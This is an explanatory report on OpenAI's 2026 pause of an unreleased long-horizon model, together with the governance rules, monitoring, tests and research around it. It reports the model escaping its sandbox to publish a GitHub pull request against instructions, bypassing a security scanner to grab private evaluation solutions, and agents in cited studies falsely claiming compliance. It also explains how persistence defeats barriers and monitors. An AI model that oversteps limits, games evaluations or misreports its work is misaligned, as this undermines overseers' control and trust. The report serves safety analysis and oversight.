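# OpenAI's 2026 pause of a misaligned internal model and the safeguards it added

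## The model, its internal users and OpenAI's rules before the pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had temporarily cut off its staff's access to an unreleased AI model. OpenAI had built the model to work alone on one task for very long periods, and during limited use inside the company the model kept working around its restrictions. The company's existing tests had not caught this behavior. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model further, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions, and gave users better ways to inspect and control those sessions. It then restored limited staff access, several weeks before it published the report.

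An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a command line. Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a model to find out why a program has become slow and fix it, without changing anything outside the program's folder. A chatbot would reply with advice. An agent would open the files, time the program, edit a function, run the tests and read the results, continuing for as many steps as the job takes. Before and between those steps, it writes out its reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought. The full sequence of reasoning, actions and results in one session is called the trajectory.

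The agent normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model from February 2026, describes such a sandbox. In the cloud, the agent gets a container, in effect its own computer, with network access turned off by default. On a user's machine, the default settings let the agent edit files only in the current project, and the user can approve a command that has to run outside the sandbox.

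If the delay comes from a shared library outside the folder, an agent that stops and asks is following the engineer's instructions. Editing the library instead would be a misaligned action, even if it made the program run twice as fast, because a misaligned action is one that goes against what the user or developer instructed or would approve. If the engineer works for the company that built the model, and the public cannot use the model yet, the session is also an example of internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release.

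### The paused model

OpenAI did not name the paused model in July. It identified the model as the one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture two months earlier.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C, which grows only slightly faster than n because C/log log n shrinks toward zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model's proof disproves this by giving, for infinitely many values of n, arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero and so eventually exceeds any term that shrinks to zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

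OpenAI (2026) announced the result on 20 May, after a group of outside mathematicians had checked the proof. The company had tried a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems, without training it specifically for mathematics or adding machinery to search through proof strategies. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that the public had no access to the model. A general-purpose model can also work on a colleague's code. OpenAI said in July that the same persistence that lets a model stay with a hard problem also gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted.

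OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or how many employees used it. It described the internal use as "limited" and "monitored" but gave no figures for either. It also did not say when the pause began, so the pause can be dated only to some time before access returned in early summer. The missing usage figures and date matter because one of OpenAI's rules depended on the scale of internal use, and another document took effect only at the end of May.

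### Why a developer uses a model before releasing it

An unreleased model is often the best research assistant a developer has. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), a workshop paper, describes AI companies' growing reliance on highly capable models for machine-learning engineering and AI research. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also observes that the most advanced systems often go into internal use first. In July, OpenAI relied on a safety argument for this order. Test conditions never quite match real use, so a small, monitored deployment can expose faults while few people depend on the model. The argument is reasonable, but deploying internally first also means that an unknown fault first does damage in the developer's own systems.

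Those systems are unusually sensitive. An agent that works for a trusted employee may have access to the company's source code, to the computing clusters where it trains new models and to unpublished research, including the code of the safeguards themselves. After a public release, a major concern is strangers who ask the model for help with an attack, and the developer can respond with refusals, account bans and identity checks. Those measures do little about an agent inside the company. In its February system card, OpenAI gave two examples of what could go wrong if a model combined strong hacking skills, long autonomous operation and the inclination to misuse them: the model could copy itself out of the company or sabotage internal research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* also lists the danger of insiders using a powerful unreleased system for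 their own ends with nobody outside the company watching.

In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer from the safety organization Apollo Research, concluded that governance of internal deployment "appears absent". That was slightly too pessimistic about OpenAI, which had begun to monitor its internal coding agents by about September 2025. By February 2026 the system covered all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, through the standard software. But the monitoring was asynchronous, meaning that it reviewed sessions after the fact and could not stop an action under way. OpenAI conceded that this fell short of what a formal safety case for internal deployment would need.

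Two months later, in the April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that the model had the misaligned tendencies or long-range autonomy needed to secretly copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research. It based this partly on proxy tests such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and partly on staff observations that the model lost coherence and drifted from its goal over long stretches of work. Those observations are good evidence about GPT-5.5, but they offer no reassurance about the internal model, which OpenAI had designed to overcome that weakness. The company announced that model's proof within about a month.

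### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main rulebook at the time was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in the version of 15 April 2025. It is a voluntary policy that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards, and its concern is severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new kind of route, without ready precedent. The two areas that bear most on an autonomous research agent look like this:

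| Threshold | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement | Duties that apply before public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would, against a 2024 baseline | Strict security controls; for cybersecurity, also safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" |
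| Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | Fully automates AI research | "Halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls of a Critical standard |

So the Critical threshold applies whether or not OpenAI intends to release the model, while most of the High safeguards apply to deployment. The framework's list of covered deployments includes "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier, and there is a strong case that a model that had just settled a famous open problem meets that condition.

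Three bodies, made up entirely of OpenAI employees and board members, share the decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reviews a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it, then makes a recommendation. Company leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. In an emergency, the advisory group can fast-track a report while its chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership.

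The clause on large-scale internal deployment had caused a public dispute before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the paused model. In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that label. It did so as a precaution because it could not rule the capability out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of skipping the misalignment safeguards that the label should have triggered. OpenAI called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the safeguards were meant to apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

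Calvin has the better case on the text alone. The words "in conjunction with" do appear in the framework's table, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists required safeguards has no condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading does fit the rule's purpose, since a model that loses track of its task after an hour would be bad at sabotage. But the company also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, so its reading made the rule depend on a condition it could not measure well. OpenAI promised to clarify what it meant in a future version of the framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was in preparation.

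The framework's autonomy condition looks much easier to meet for the paused model, which was designed for long autonomous work, but working for a long time is not enough. The model must be able to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack. OpenAI has not said whether it rated the model High in cybersecurity. Even if it did, the company could argue that "limited" use by some employees was not "large-scale" deployment, because the framework sets no numerical threshold for that term.

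A neighboring clause is more likely to have applied. The framework also lists long-range autonomy as a Research Category, an area that OpenAI studies but does not yet track formally. For that category, it calls for a "misalignment" safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked area, with no limit of scale. OpenAI was already treating its recent models as High in biology, so a stronger general-purpose successor would probably have qualified. If the paused model had long-range autonomy in the framework's sense, OpenAI's own rules arguably required a written case that the model's misalignment was under control. The July account mentions neither such a document nor the Preparedness Framework.

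The Critical threshold is also open to interpretation. After OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts argued that the models had crossed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading but said OpenAI could dispute this over the requirement of exploits "of all severity levels" (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*). In practice, the advisory group and company leadership judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

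### The Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May 2026, eight days after the Erdős announcement, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its main purpose is to set out how the company meets its legal obligations under new rules in California and the European Union. In the accompanying announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks. The date of the pause is unknown, so the new document may have been in force at the time or may have been published shortly afterwards.

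It covers models that OpenAI has made available outside the company. It covers models in internal use only "in some cases", and only for risks that come from "circumventing oversight mechanisms". This is close to what the paused model did, but OpenAI did not specify which cases it meant. Unlike the older framework, the document also includes loss of control as a risk category. This category covers the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and also covers a model that evades the controls of its developer or user.

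OpenAI divided loss of control into three tiers. In the lowest tier, a model reliably completes complex tasks but deceives only in narrow scenarios where a tester has prompted it to. In the middle tier, a model performs about as well as a human expert on long, complex work and can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. One example is a model that can find and exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. In the top tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. OpenAI called the tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. It attached no specific safeguard to any of them, whereas the older framework pairs each threshold with a duty.

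OpenAI's rule for internal use depends on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is within acceptable levels, OpenAI may approve the model "for continued development and internal use (where applicable)". If it exceeds them, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further mitigation. But the rule concerns "systemic" risk, which OpenAI tied to severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An agent that leaves its sandbox to finish a routine task falls far short of that threshold.

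### Whether any rule called for a pause

Neither document required OpenAI to pause a model for misaligned behavior below a capability threshold. The Preparedness Framework explicitly required a halt only at the Critical threshold, and its fast track was for a rapidly developing risk of severe harm. If evidence emerged that safeguards were not working as expected, OpenAI committed to "review the sufficiency of our safeguards", but that review could end with the model still running.

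A passage in an appendix comes closer, listing arguments OpenAI might use to show that a High-capability model is safe despite possible misalignment. One argument is that the model consistently follows instructions, and OpenAI named a model "trying to escape a container" as evidence against it. OpenAI had therefore identified nearly the behavior it later saw as a warning sign more than a year before the pause. But the appendix only gives illustrations, and the warning sign doesn't automatically trigger any action.

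The incident procedures in the Frontier Governance Framework give OpenAI more discretion. Its response teams investigate reports from automated monitoring and employees and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain incidents". Pausing a model is an obvious way to contain an incident, so the clause permits a pause but does not require one. The detailed rules are in a separate AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework only summarizes. That plan may say when staff must suspend a model, but outsiders cannot check.

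The Preparedness Framework is a policy about catastrophes, so it arguably did not need rules for every disobedient agent. OpenAI noted in it that the company's wider safety work deals with many lesser harms. The lack of a written trigger did not stop OpenAI from acting, since leadership could suspend a deployment whenever it chose. But there was no public standard for that choice. A reader of the rules in the spring of 2026 could not have worked out how much misbehavior would lead OpenAI to withdraw an unreleased model from its staff, or what the company would have to demonstrate before giving the model back.

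## What the model did and the decision to pause it

OpenAI described two incidents that occurred while it was using the model internally. In one, the model published a result on a public website after staff had told it to report only internally. In the other, it tried to get other systems' answers to a problem it was supposed to solve. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, neither incident did serious damage.

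### The GitHub pull request

The first incident happened while OpenAI was trying out the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in training a small language model efficiently. METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, described the contest as a small-scale version of the training that produces large language models. OpenAI's model worked on a track that counts training steps. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), contestants on that track may change only the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the language model at each step) and the settings around it, not the data or the language model's design. The record goes to whoever reaches a target error in the fewest steps.

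One of those settings is the learning rate, the size of the adjustment at each step. Contestants shrink it toward the end of a run, in what they call a cooldown, so that the language model settles instead of overshooting. OpenAI's model came up with a cooldown called PowerCool, which follows a power law. In its simplest form, such a law makes the learning rate proportional to x^p, where x is the fraction of the cooldown remaining. The rate falls in a straight line if p = 1, and is down to a quarter of its starting value by the halfway point if p = 2. OpenAI reported that PowerCool improved the result significantly.

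OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions are to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and anyone can read it if the project is public. The model followed the contest's instructions. The sandbox was supposed to prevent outside access, but after about an hour of trying, the model found a weakness in it and opened pull request number 287.

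The two instructions conflicted, but this was easy to resolve. The Slack instruction came from the people who had set the task and covered exactly this case, while the contest's instructions addressed contestants in general. An agent that was still unsure could have asked which to follow.

OpenAI later found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. Forgetting might explain why the model chose the wrong destination, but not why it spent an hour on the sandbox. The blocked connection was a second sign that the developer did not want the model to go online, but the model treated it as an obstacle. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also doubted that forgetting was the real problem and argued that the model's goals were overriding its instructions.

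A few months earlier, in April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its model Mythos had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher. OpenAI's model left its sandbox without being asked, but Anthropic had instructed Mythos to try to escape, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### What happened to the leaked result

OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but several contestants had already read it and used the idea. Six later records, at 3,030, 2,990, 2,930, 2,925, 2,900 and 2,890 steps, cite it.

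Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced the 2,930-step entry. The AI company Prime Intellect had run two coding agents on the contest for about two weeks, one using Opus 4.7 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Together they made roughly 10,000 training runs. Both agents could read the contest's current pull requests, and Opus built PowerCool into its entry and credited the source. *OpenAI未发布模型在测试中逃出沙箱*, an article in the Chinese technology publication AGI Hunt, pointed out that this credit appears on the same line as those for human contestants.

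A citation does not show how much PowerCool helped. In *Contra-Muon and Soft-Muon*, Nilin (2026) attributed the 3,030-step record to a schedule that moves from one variant of the optimizer to another, but did not mention PowerCool. Opus's entry combined a power-law learning rate with several other changes, many from human contestants.

The leak also complicated a comparison between humans and AI. METR values contests like this one partly because a long history of records gives a rough sense of how much human effort the progress took. Prime Intellect reported that Opus had beaten a "human baseline" of 2,990 steps, and concluded that the agents needed human records to build on. But that baseline is one of the six records that cite the pull request, so it already drew on an idea from an unreleased AI model. Prime Intellect published its findings on 14 May, two months before OpenAI disclosed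 how the idea had reached GitHub.

By late July the pull request had disappeared from the site, but AGI Hunt found that a copy of the code was still public. Other people's entries also still used the idea, which removing the page could not change. The leaked material was a harmless trick for training small models, but OpenAI would have had just as much trouble taking back its source code if that had leaked.

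### The private solutions

OpenAI gave fewer details about the second incident. While working on a problem, the model noticed that other systems had already submitted successful solutions, which were private. It tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's backend, the part of the testing system that users do not normally see. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, but the model found a way around it. OpenAI did not say whether the model obtained the solutions. If it had, and nobody had noticed, its score would not have measured its ability to solve the problem.

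The model wrote in its comments to the user, and in its chain of thought, that it was trying to get around the scanner. The bypass is very unlikely to have been an accident, because the model had recognized the scanner as a restriction beforehand.

This openness helps anyone who has to monitor such a model, because a monitor can find a written plan. But Mowshowitz cautioned that in most known escapes, the model broke out to report finished work, and a model that got out for another reason might leave no such notice. OpenAI's first incident is an extreme example of a visible escape, because a pull request on a popular public project is about as visible as a breach can be.

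### Why persistence raises the risk

OpenAI wrote that earlier models would stop and return to the user when they ran into a barrier, but the paused model often kept trying.

Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent of one another. One attempt fails 99% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. For a chance p per attempt and n attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table also includes a barrier that is ten times as strong:

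| Attempts | Chance of a breach at 1% per attempt | Chance of a breach at 0.1% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Making the barrier ten times as strong only means the model needs ten times as many attempts. A model that works for days may well get through even the stronger barrier, although one that stops after two or three tries will rarely get through either.

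Real attempts are not independent. If the sandbox has no weakness the model can find, every attempt will fail and the table overstates the risk. But the table understates the risk if the model learns from its failures, because its chances then improve as it goes. OpenAI saw signs of such learning and wrote that a model working over long periods "can learn the blind spots of an approval system".

Repeated attempts also give the developer more chances to notice. Suppose a monitor catches one failed attempt in ten and then ends the session. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the model has about a 9% chance of getting through before the monitor stops it, however long the session would otherwise have run. But this depends on failed attempts having a consequence. If a barrier refuses a request and lets the agent carry on, the agent loses only time. Mowshowitz similarly argued that a sufficiently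 advanced system that can see what gets flagged, and faces no penalty for failing, will eventually find something that doesn't get flagged.

It is unclear how new the behavior was. OpenAI wrote that previous models would "simply stop" at such constraints. But in describing the speedrun, it wrote that earlier models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" and gave up on the pull request. The second description suggests that some earlier models had also looked for a way out, but with less persistence or skill. If they had, the inclination to get around a sandbox predated the paused model, and OpenAI could have seen it as a warning. Mowshowitz objected to the second description because he considers a model searching for holes in its sandbox a serious problem whether or not it finds one.

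### Why the existing checks and tests missed it

Many safeguards for AI agents judge one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. This works well when a single step causes the harm, such as deleting a database, but badly when the harm comes from how the steps combine.

A company might tell an agent not to share its customer list. The agent could then copy the list into a report, save the report in a project folder, and later publish the folder, including the list, in a routine website update. Because the agent has permission to read the list, write reports and update the website, a check that looks only at the current command would allow all three steps.

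Stricter rules for single actions would not help much. If the report had contained a price list, the same three commands would have been ordinary work, so a rule that blocked them would make the agent useless for that job. Asking the user to approve every step would not help much either. An agent that works for days might need hundreds of approvals, and a user who sees one command out of context has little more information than the automatic check has. OpenAI concluded that a safeguard also has to assess what outcome a sequence of actions is leading toward.

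OpenAI illustrated this weakness with the incident involving the private solutions, but the example only partly fits. The later steps may each have looked acceptable, but by then the scanner had already blocked one attempt and the model had written down its intention. A person watching the session would have had good reason to step in well before the end.

Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI did not explain why its existing system caught the behavior only afterward. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents runs asynchronously, which may partly explain the delay, but OpenAI did not say whether that monitor covered the paused model.

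The tests OpenAI ran before giving staff access had a different weakness. OpenAI acknowledged that tests intended for models with shorter tasks may miss what a long-running model does. For example, a model with a hypothetical 1% chance of breaking out per attempt would do so in about 5% of test sessions that end after five attempts. A tester who ran ten such sessions would probably see no breach, but a single session of 100 attempts in real use would more likely than not contain one. If earlier models usually stopped at the first barrier, testers had little reason to run longer sessions.

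OpenAI was using the speedrun to evaluate the model's research ability. The speedrun gave the model a realistic task, a plausible reason to go online and enough time to look for a way to do so. A safety test that lacked any of these might never have revealed the problem.

### The pause

OpenAI wrote that it paused internal deployment "due to incidents like these". Employees in the limited rollout lost access to the model, but the project continued, and some staff must have kept running the model to retrain and test it.

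OpenAI said it paused the model because it had failed in new ways and the existing tests had not captured those failures. The second reason is arguably more important. A leaked training trick and an attempt to copy some answers are minor harms in themselves, but OpenAI had relied on its tests when it decided to let staff use the model. After these failures, a good result on the same tests was weak evidence about what else the model might do on the company's systems.

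An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon wrote that the company had taken down "a well loved system" and had done so "at expense to internal acceleration", meaning the use of AI to speed up OpenAI's own research. Mowshowitz, who quoted the remark, gave the company credit for taking the model offline. Nobody at OpenAI said how much work was lost, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a lot. The company also stood to gain from the safety work, which OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck described as a way to make the model fit for release, according to AGI Hunt.

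Public records narrow down the dates. AGI Hunt found that the surviving copy of the leaked code is dated 8 May 2026. The pull request must have been public by 14 May, when Prime Intellect announced the record that credits it. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 20 July, not in May as Fortune reported. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) treated the incident as separate from the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI announced a day later.

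OpenAI's wording implies that the leak was one of the incidents that led to the pause. If so, the pause began no earlier than about 8 May. On 20 July, OpenAI wrote that it had started to restore access "several weeks ago". If "several" means at least three, staff began to regain access by the end of June, so the pause lasted about seven weeks at most and may have been much shorter. Staff may already have lost access to the model by 20 May, when OpenAI announced the Erdős proof, the model's most famous result.

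OpenAI did not disclose who decided on the pause, by what rule, or exactly how long it lasted. It also did not say how many incidents there were, though the phrase "incidents like these" and the remark that the model "often" kept trying suggest more than two. Nor did it give the number of sessions, which is needed to judge how common the failures were. Ten failures would make the model barely usable if there were only 100 sessions, but would be a rare problem if there were 100,000.

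The date the pause began would be the most useful fact for judging how OpenAI handled the problem. The company must have known about the pull request soon after it appeared, because it closed the request quickly. If the pause followed within days, one public breach was enough for OpenAI to take a valued model away from its staff. But employees kept using the model for weeks after the company knew the model could get out of its sandbox if the pause didn't begin until June.

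## New tests and training built from the failures

While its staff had no access to the model, OpenAI turned the failures into tests meant to reveal problems that the old tests had missed. It also trained the model further to make those problems rarer.

### From a failure to a repeatable test

An incident-derived evaluation is a test built from a failure observed in real use. OpenAI did not publish the ones it developed from the paused model's failures, but the GitHub incident is simple enough to show how one could work.

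Testers would first rebuild the environment with the same speedrun code, the same tools and a sandbox that blocks the network. They would need to replace GitHub with a copy inside the lab so that a breach leaks nothing. They would keep the instruction to post only to Slack, along with the contest's request for a pull request, which had led the model to go online. Each session would be allowed to last several hours.

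Next, the testers have to define a violation. If they count only pull requests that leave the sandbox, a model that spends five hours looking for a way out and finds none gets a perfect score. A stricter definition would count the search too. The testers also need a control version of the test in which the user allows posting to GitHub. A model that still refuses to post there has become less useful without becoming more obedient.

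*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents 97 simulated office tasks with most of these parts. In each task, the agent can reach the goal only by breaking a certain rule, and a control version omits that rule. A program checks the logs and final state of the simulated systems for violations and ignores the agent's own account of its work. This is a sensible precaution, because in 12 of the 20 violations by Google's Gemma 4 26B that the researchers examined closely, the agent's final report falsely claimed that it had complied.

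The testers run the test many times because the same model can behave differently each time. A model that breaks the rule in 3% of runs still has about a 5% chance of producing 100 clean runs. So 100 clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above roughly 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes about 1,000 clean runs, which requires a lot of computing time if each one lasts for hours.

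### Making the tests resemble real work

OpenAI wrote that a test is most useful if it reflects both the length and the mix of real sessions. Mathematics contests, for example, reveal little about what a model will do for engineers who mostly use it to debug software. Hand-written tests are especially prone to this problem. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) warned in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that such tests can be narrow or unrepresentative, and that a model may recognize them as tests. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will then get a misleadingly good score.

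OpenAI already had evidence from chatbots that realistic tests predict behavior better. In a method it calls deployment simulation, a new model answers users' past requests, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, OpenAI tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at any data from real use.

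*Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* compared the method with simpler ones for types of misbehavior whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation gave better estimates than the previous model's rates in 8 of 11 cases, and than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases. During the simulation, the models suspected they were being tested about as often as they did in real use.

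Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because each action changes what the agent sees next. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reported that its method also works for agents that use tools, and that developers can use it before an internal deployment. But sessions that last for days are much harder to simulate than a single reply.

A model's behavior also depends on the software and standing instructions around it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI used the incident to build another test, which measures how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* gave preliminary results showing that this rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's commercial products instead of the sparser ones it uses for research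 models. A developer that tested only the commercial setup could therefore badly underestimate the risk in its own research systems.

OpenAI wrote that improving the paused model's results on the incident-derived tests also led to safer behavior in real use. But it gave no numbers, and it changed several things at once. When staff regained access, they also had a monitor that could pause sessions and better tools for inspecting them, so there could have been fewer harmful outcomes even if the model had not improved. OpenAI could separate these effects by counting how often several versions of the model tried to get around a restriction, including attempts the monitor stopped. If the versions that did better on the tests also made fewer attempts in real sessions, that would support OpenAI's claim.

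### Training the model to remember its instructions

In the one example OpenAI gave of how it changed the model's behavior, it trained the model to remember instructions better in long sessions. The model stayed aligned for longer afterward. OpenAI did not say how it did the training. One plausible method is reinforcement learning on long tasks that state a limit at the start, with a reward only if the model finishes the task and stays within the limit.

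Early research on long sessions mostly focused on whether agents drift from their main goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund with one goal, such as cutting emissions, while news articles and emails pushed them toward another, such as profit. All four models drifted to some degree, though the best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

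In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Only GPT-4o-mini, the oldest, still drifted noticeably over 30 steps of trading. However, several of the newer models drifted when they took over a session in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, and some of these identified the right goal but did not fully act on it.

The paused model, by contrast, kept pursuing its goal throughout but broke the limits on how to reach it. Experiments on rules and prohibitions are therefore more relevant.

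An agent can stop following a rule for two reasons. As text accumulates in the context window (the text the model can read at one time), a rule there may have less influence. The session may also outgrow the window, in which case the software usually has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary, a step called compaction. If the summary omits the rule, the agent no longer has it.

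Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, studied rules that stay in the context window. In 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models, the agent read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions. In the most striking case, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16, while it included a required incident number every time. This matters here because "post only to Slack" is in effect a prohibition. But these were formatting rules, and a model might treat a security limit more seriously. Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke the rules, so the decay is not inevitable.

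The evidence on compaction is stronger. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails to delete but not to act until the user said so. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue that did not give it permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions.

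Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to break it. They never did so while they could see the rule, but compaction raised the rate to 30%. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared summaries that kept the limits on an agent's authority with summaries that omitted them. In all three experiments, the result depended heavily on whether the rule survived:

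| Experiment | Violations when the summary kept the rule | Violations when it dropped the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 8% (2 of 25 sessions) | 37% (28 of 75 sessions) |
| Chen, a rechecked sample | 0% of 18 sessions | 40% of 63 sessions |
| *The Missing Boundary* | 0% | 87% |

Chen also edited the summaries. One model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it, and the violations stopped when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is good evidence that the missing rule caused them. It also suggests that software could prevent such violations, without any training, by copying the rules back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, this brought violations back to zero and added only about 47 tokens.

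Summaries also tend to lose the rules that matter for safety. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) examined 269 instructions from real coding sessions. Summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it is building from its files, but those files rarely record what it must not touch. In a separate experiment, summaries by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 of the task's three rules against cheating.

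OpenAI's explanation is therefore credible. A model that works for days almost certainly outgrows its context window many times, and training it to carry its instructions forward should prevent some violations. But Salle and colleagues also found that agents began to cheat before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why those agents started. The researchers suggested that cheating may even cause the rules to be lost, since an agent that is breaking a rule has little incentive to include it in its summary.

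### Whether the model forgot or put its goal first

Mowshowitz accepted that better memory had probably helped somewhat, but thought it did not fix the central problem, which was that the model put its goal above its instructions. OpenAI had mentioned memory only as an example, and said more generally that it had made the model less likely to take unwanted actions without permission. It did not describe what else it had done, so the disagreement is mainly about how far memory accounts for the problem.

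Remembering a rule and obeying it are separate abilities, and *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) also distinguishes them. When Wang and colleagues restated the user's limit right after compaction in the email experiment, unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13 sessions in 100. Forgetting therefore seems to have caused more than half of the deletions, but in 13 sessions agents deleted emails despite the reminder.

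In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) found that agents under time pressure rarely defied a rule at once. As evidence grew that they could not finish the task within the rules, the agents began to describe a strict rule as a negotiable guideline. Without the time pressure, the same situation led to a justified refusal.

*Unfinished-Bench* offers the best evidence for Mowshowitz's view. Lee and colleagues ran 12 models with and without persistence, which they induced by telling the agent to finish the task and sending up to six automatic reminders when it stopped early. Persistence raised violations of rules in company documents from 32.2% to 43.6%. In 98.3% of the violations by persistent agents, the agent had been shown the rule before it first used the relevant work tools. The researchers had another AI model read the reasoning in 98 of these cases, and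 in 87 of them the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. In the wider sample of violations that occurred only with persistence, agents most often justified the violation by citing the user's goal.

These results do not apply directly to the paused model. Lee and colleagues tested only open models that were prompted to persist, whereas OpenAI had built its model for long autonomous work. The tested models also differed widely. When prompted to persist, gpt-oss-120b broke document rules in 89.7% of runs and GLM 5.3 in only 1%. Persistence therefore does not necessarily make a model disobedient, although it usually made the tested models less obedient.

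Forgetting is still a reasonable explanation for part of the GitHub incident. The persistent agents in *Unfinished-Bench* broke the user's explicit rules in only 8.5% of runs. This low rate makes it a little more likely that the paused model had lost track of the Slack instruction rather than openly overridden it.

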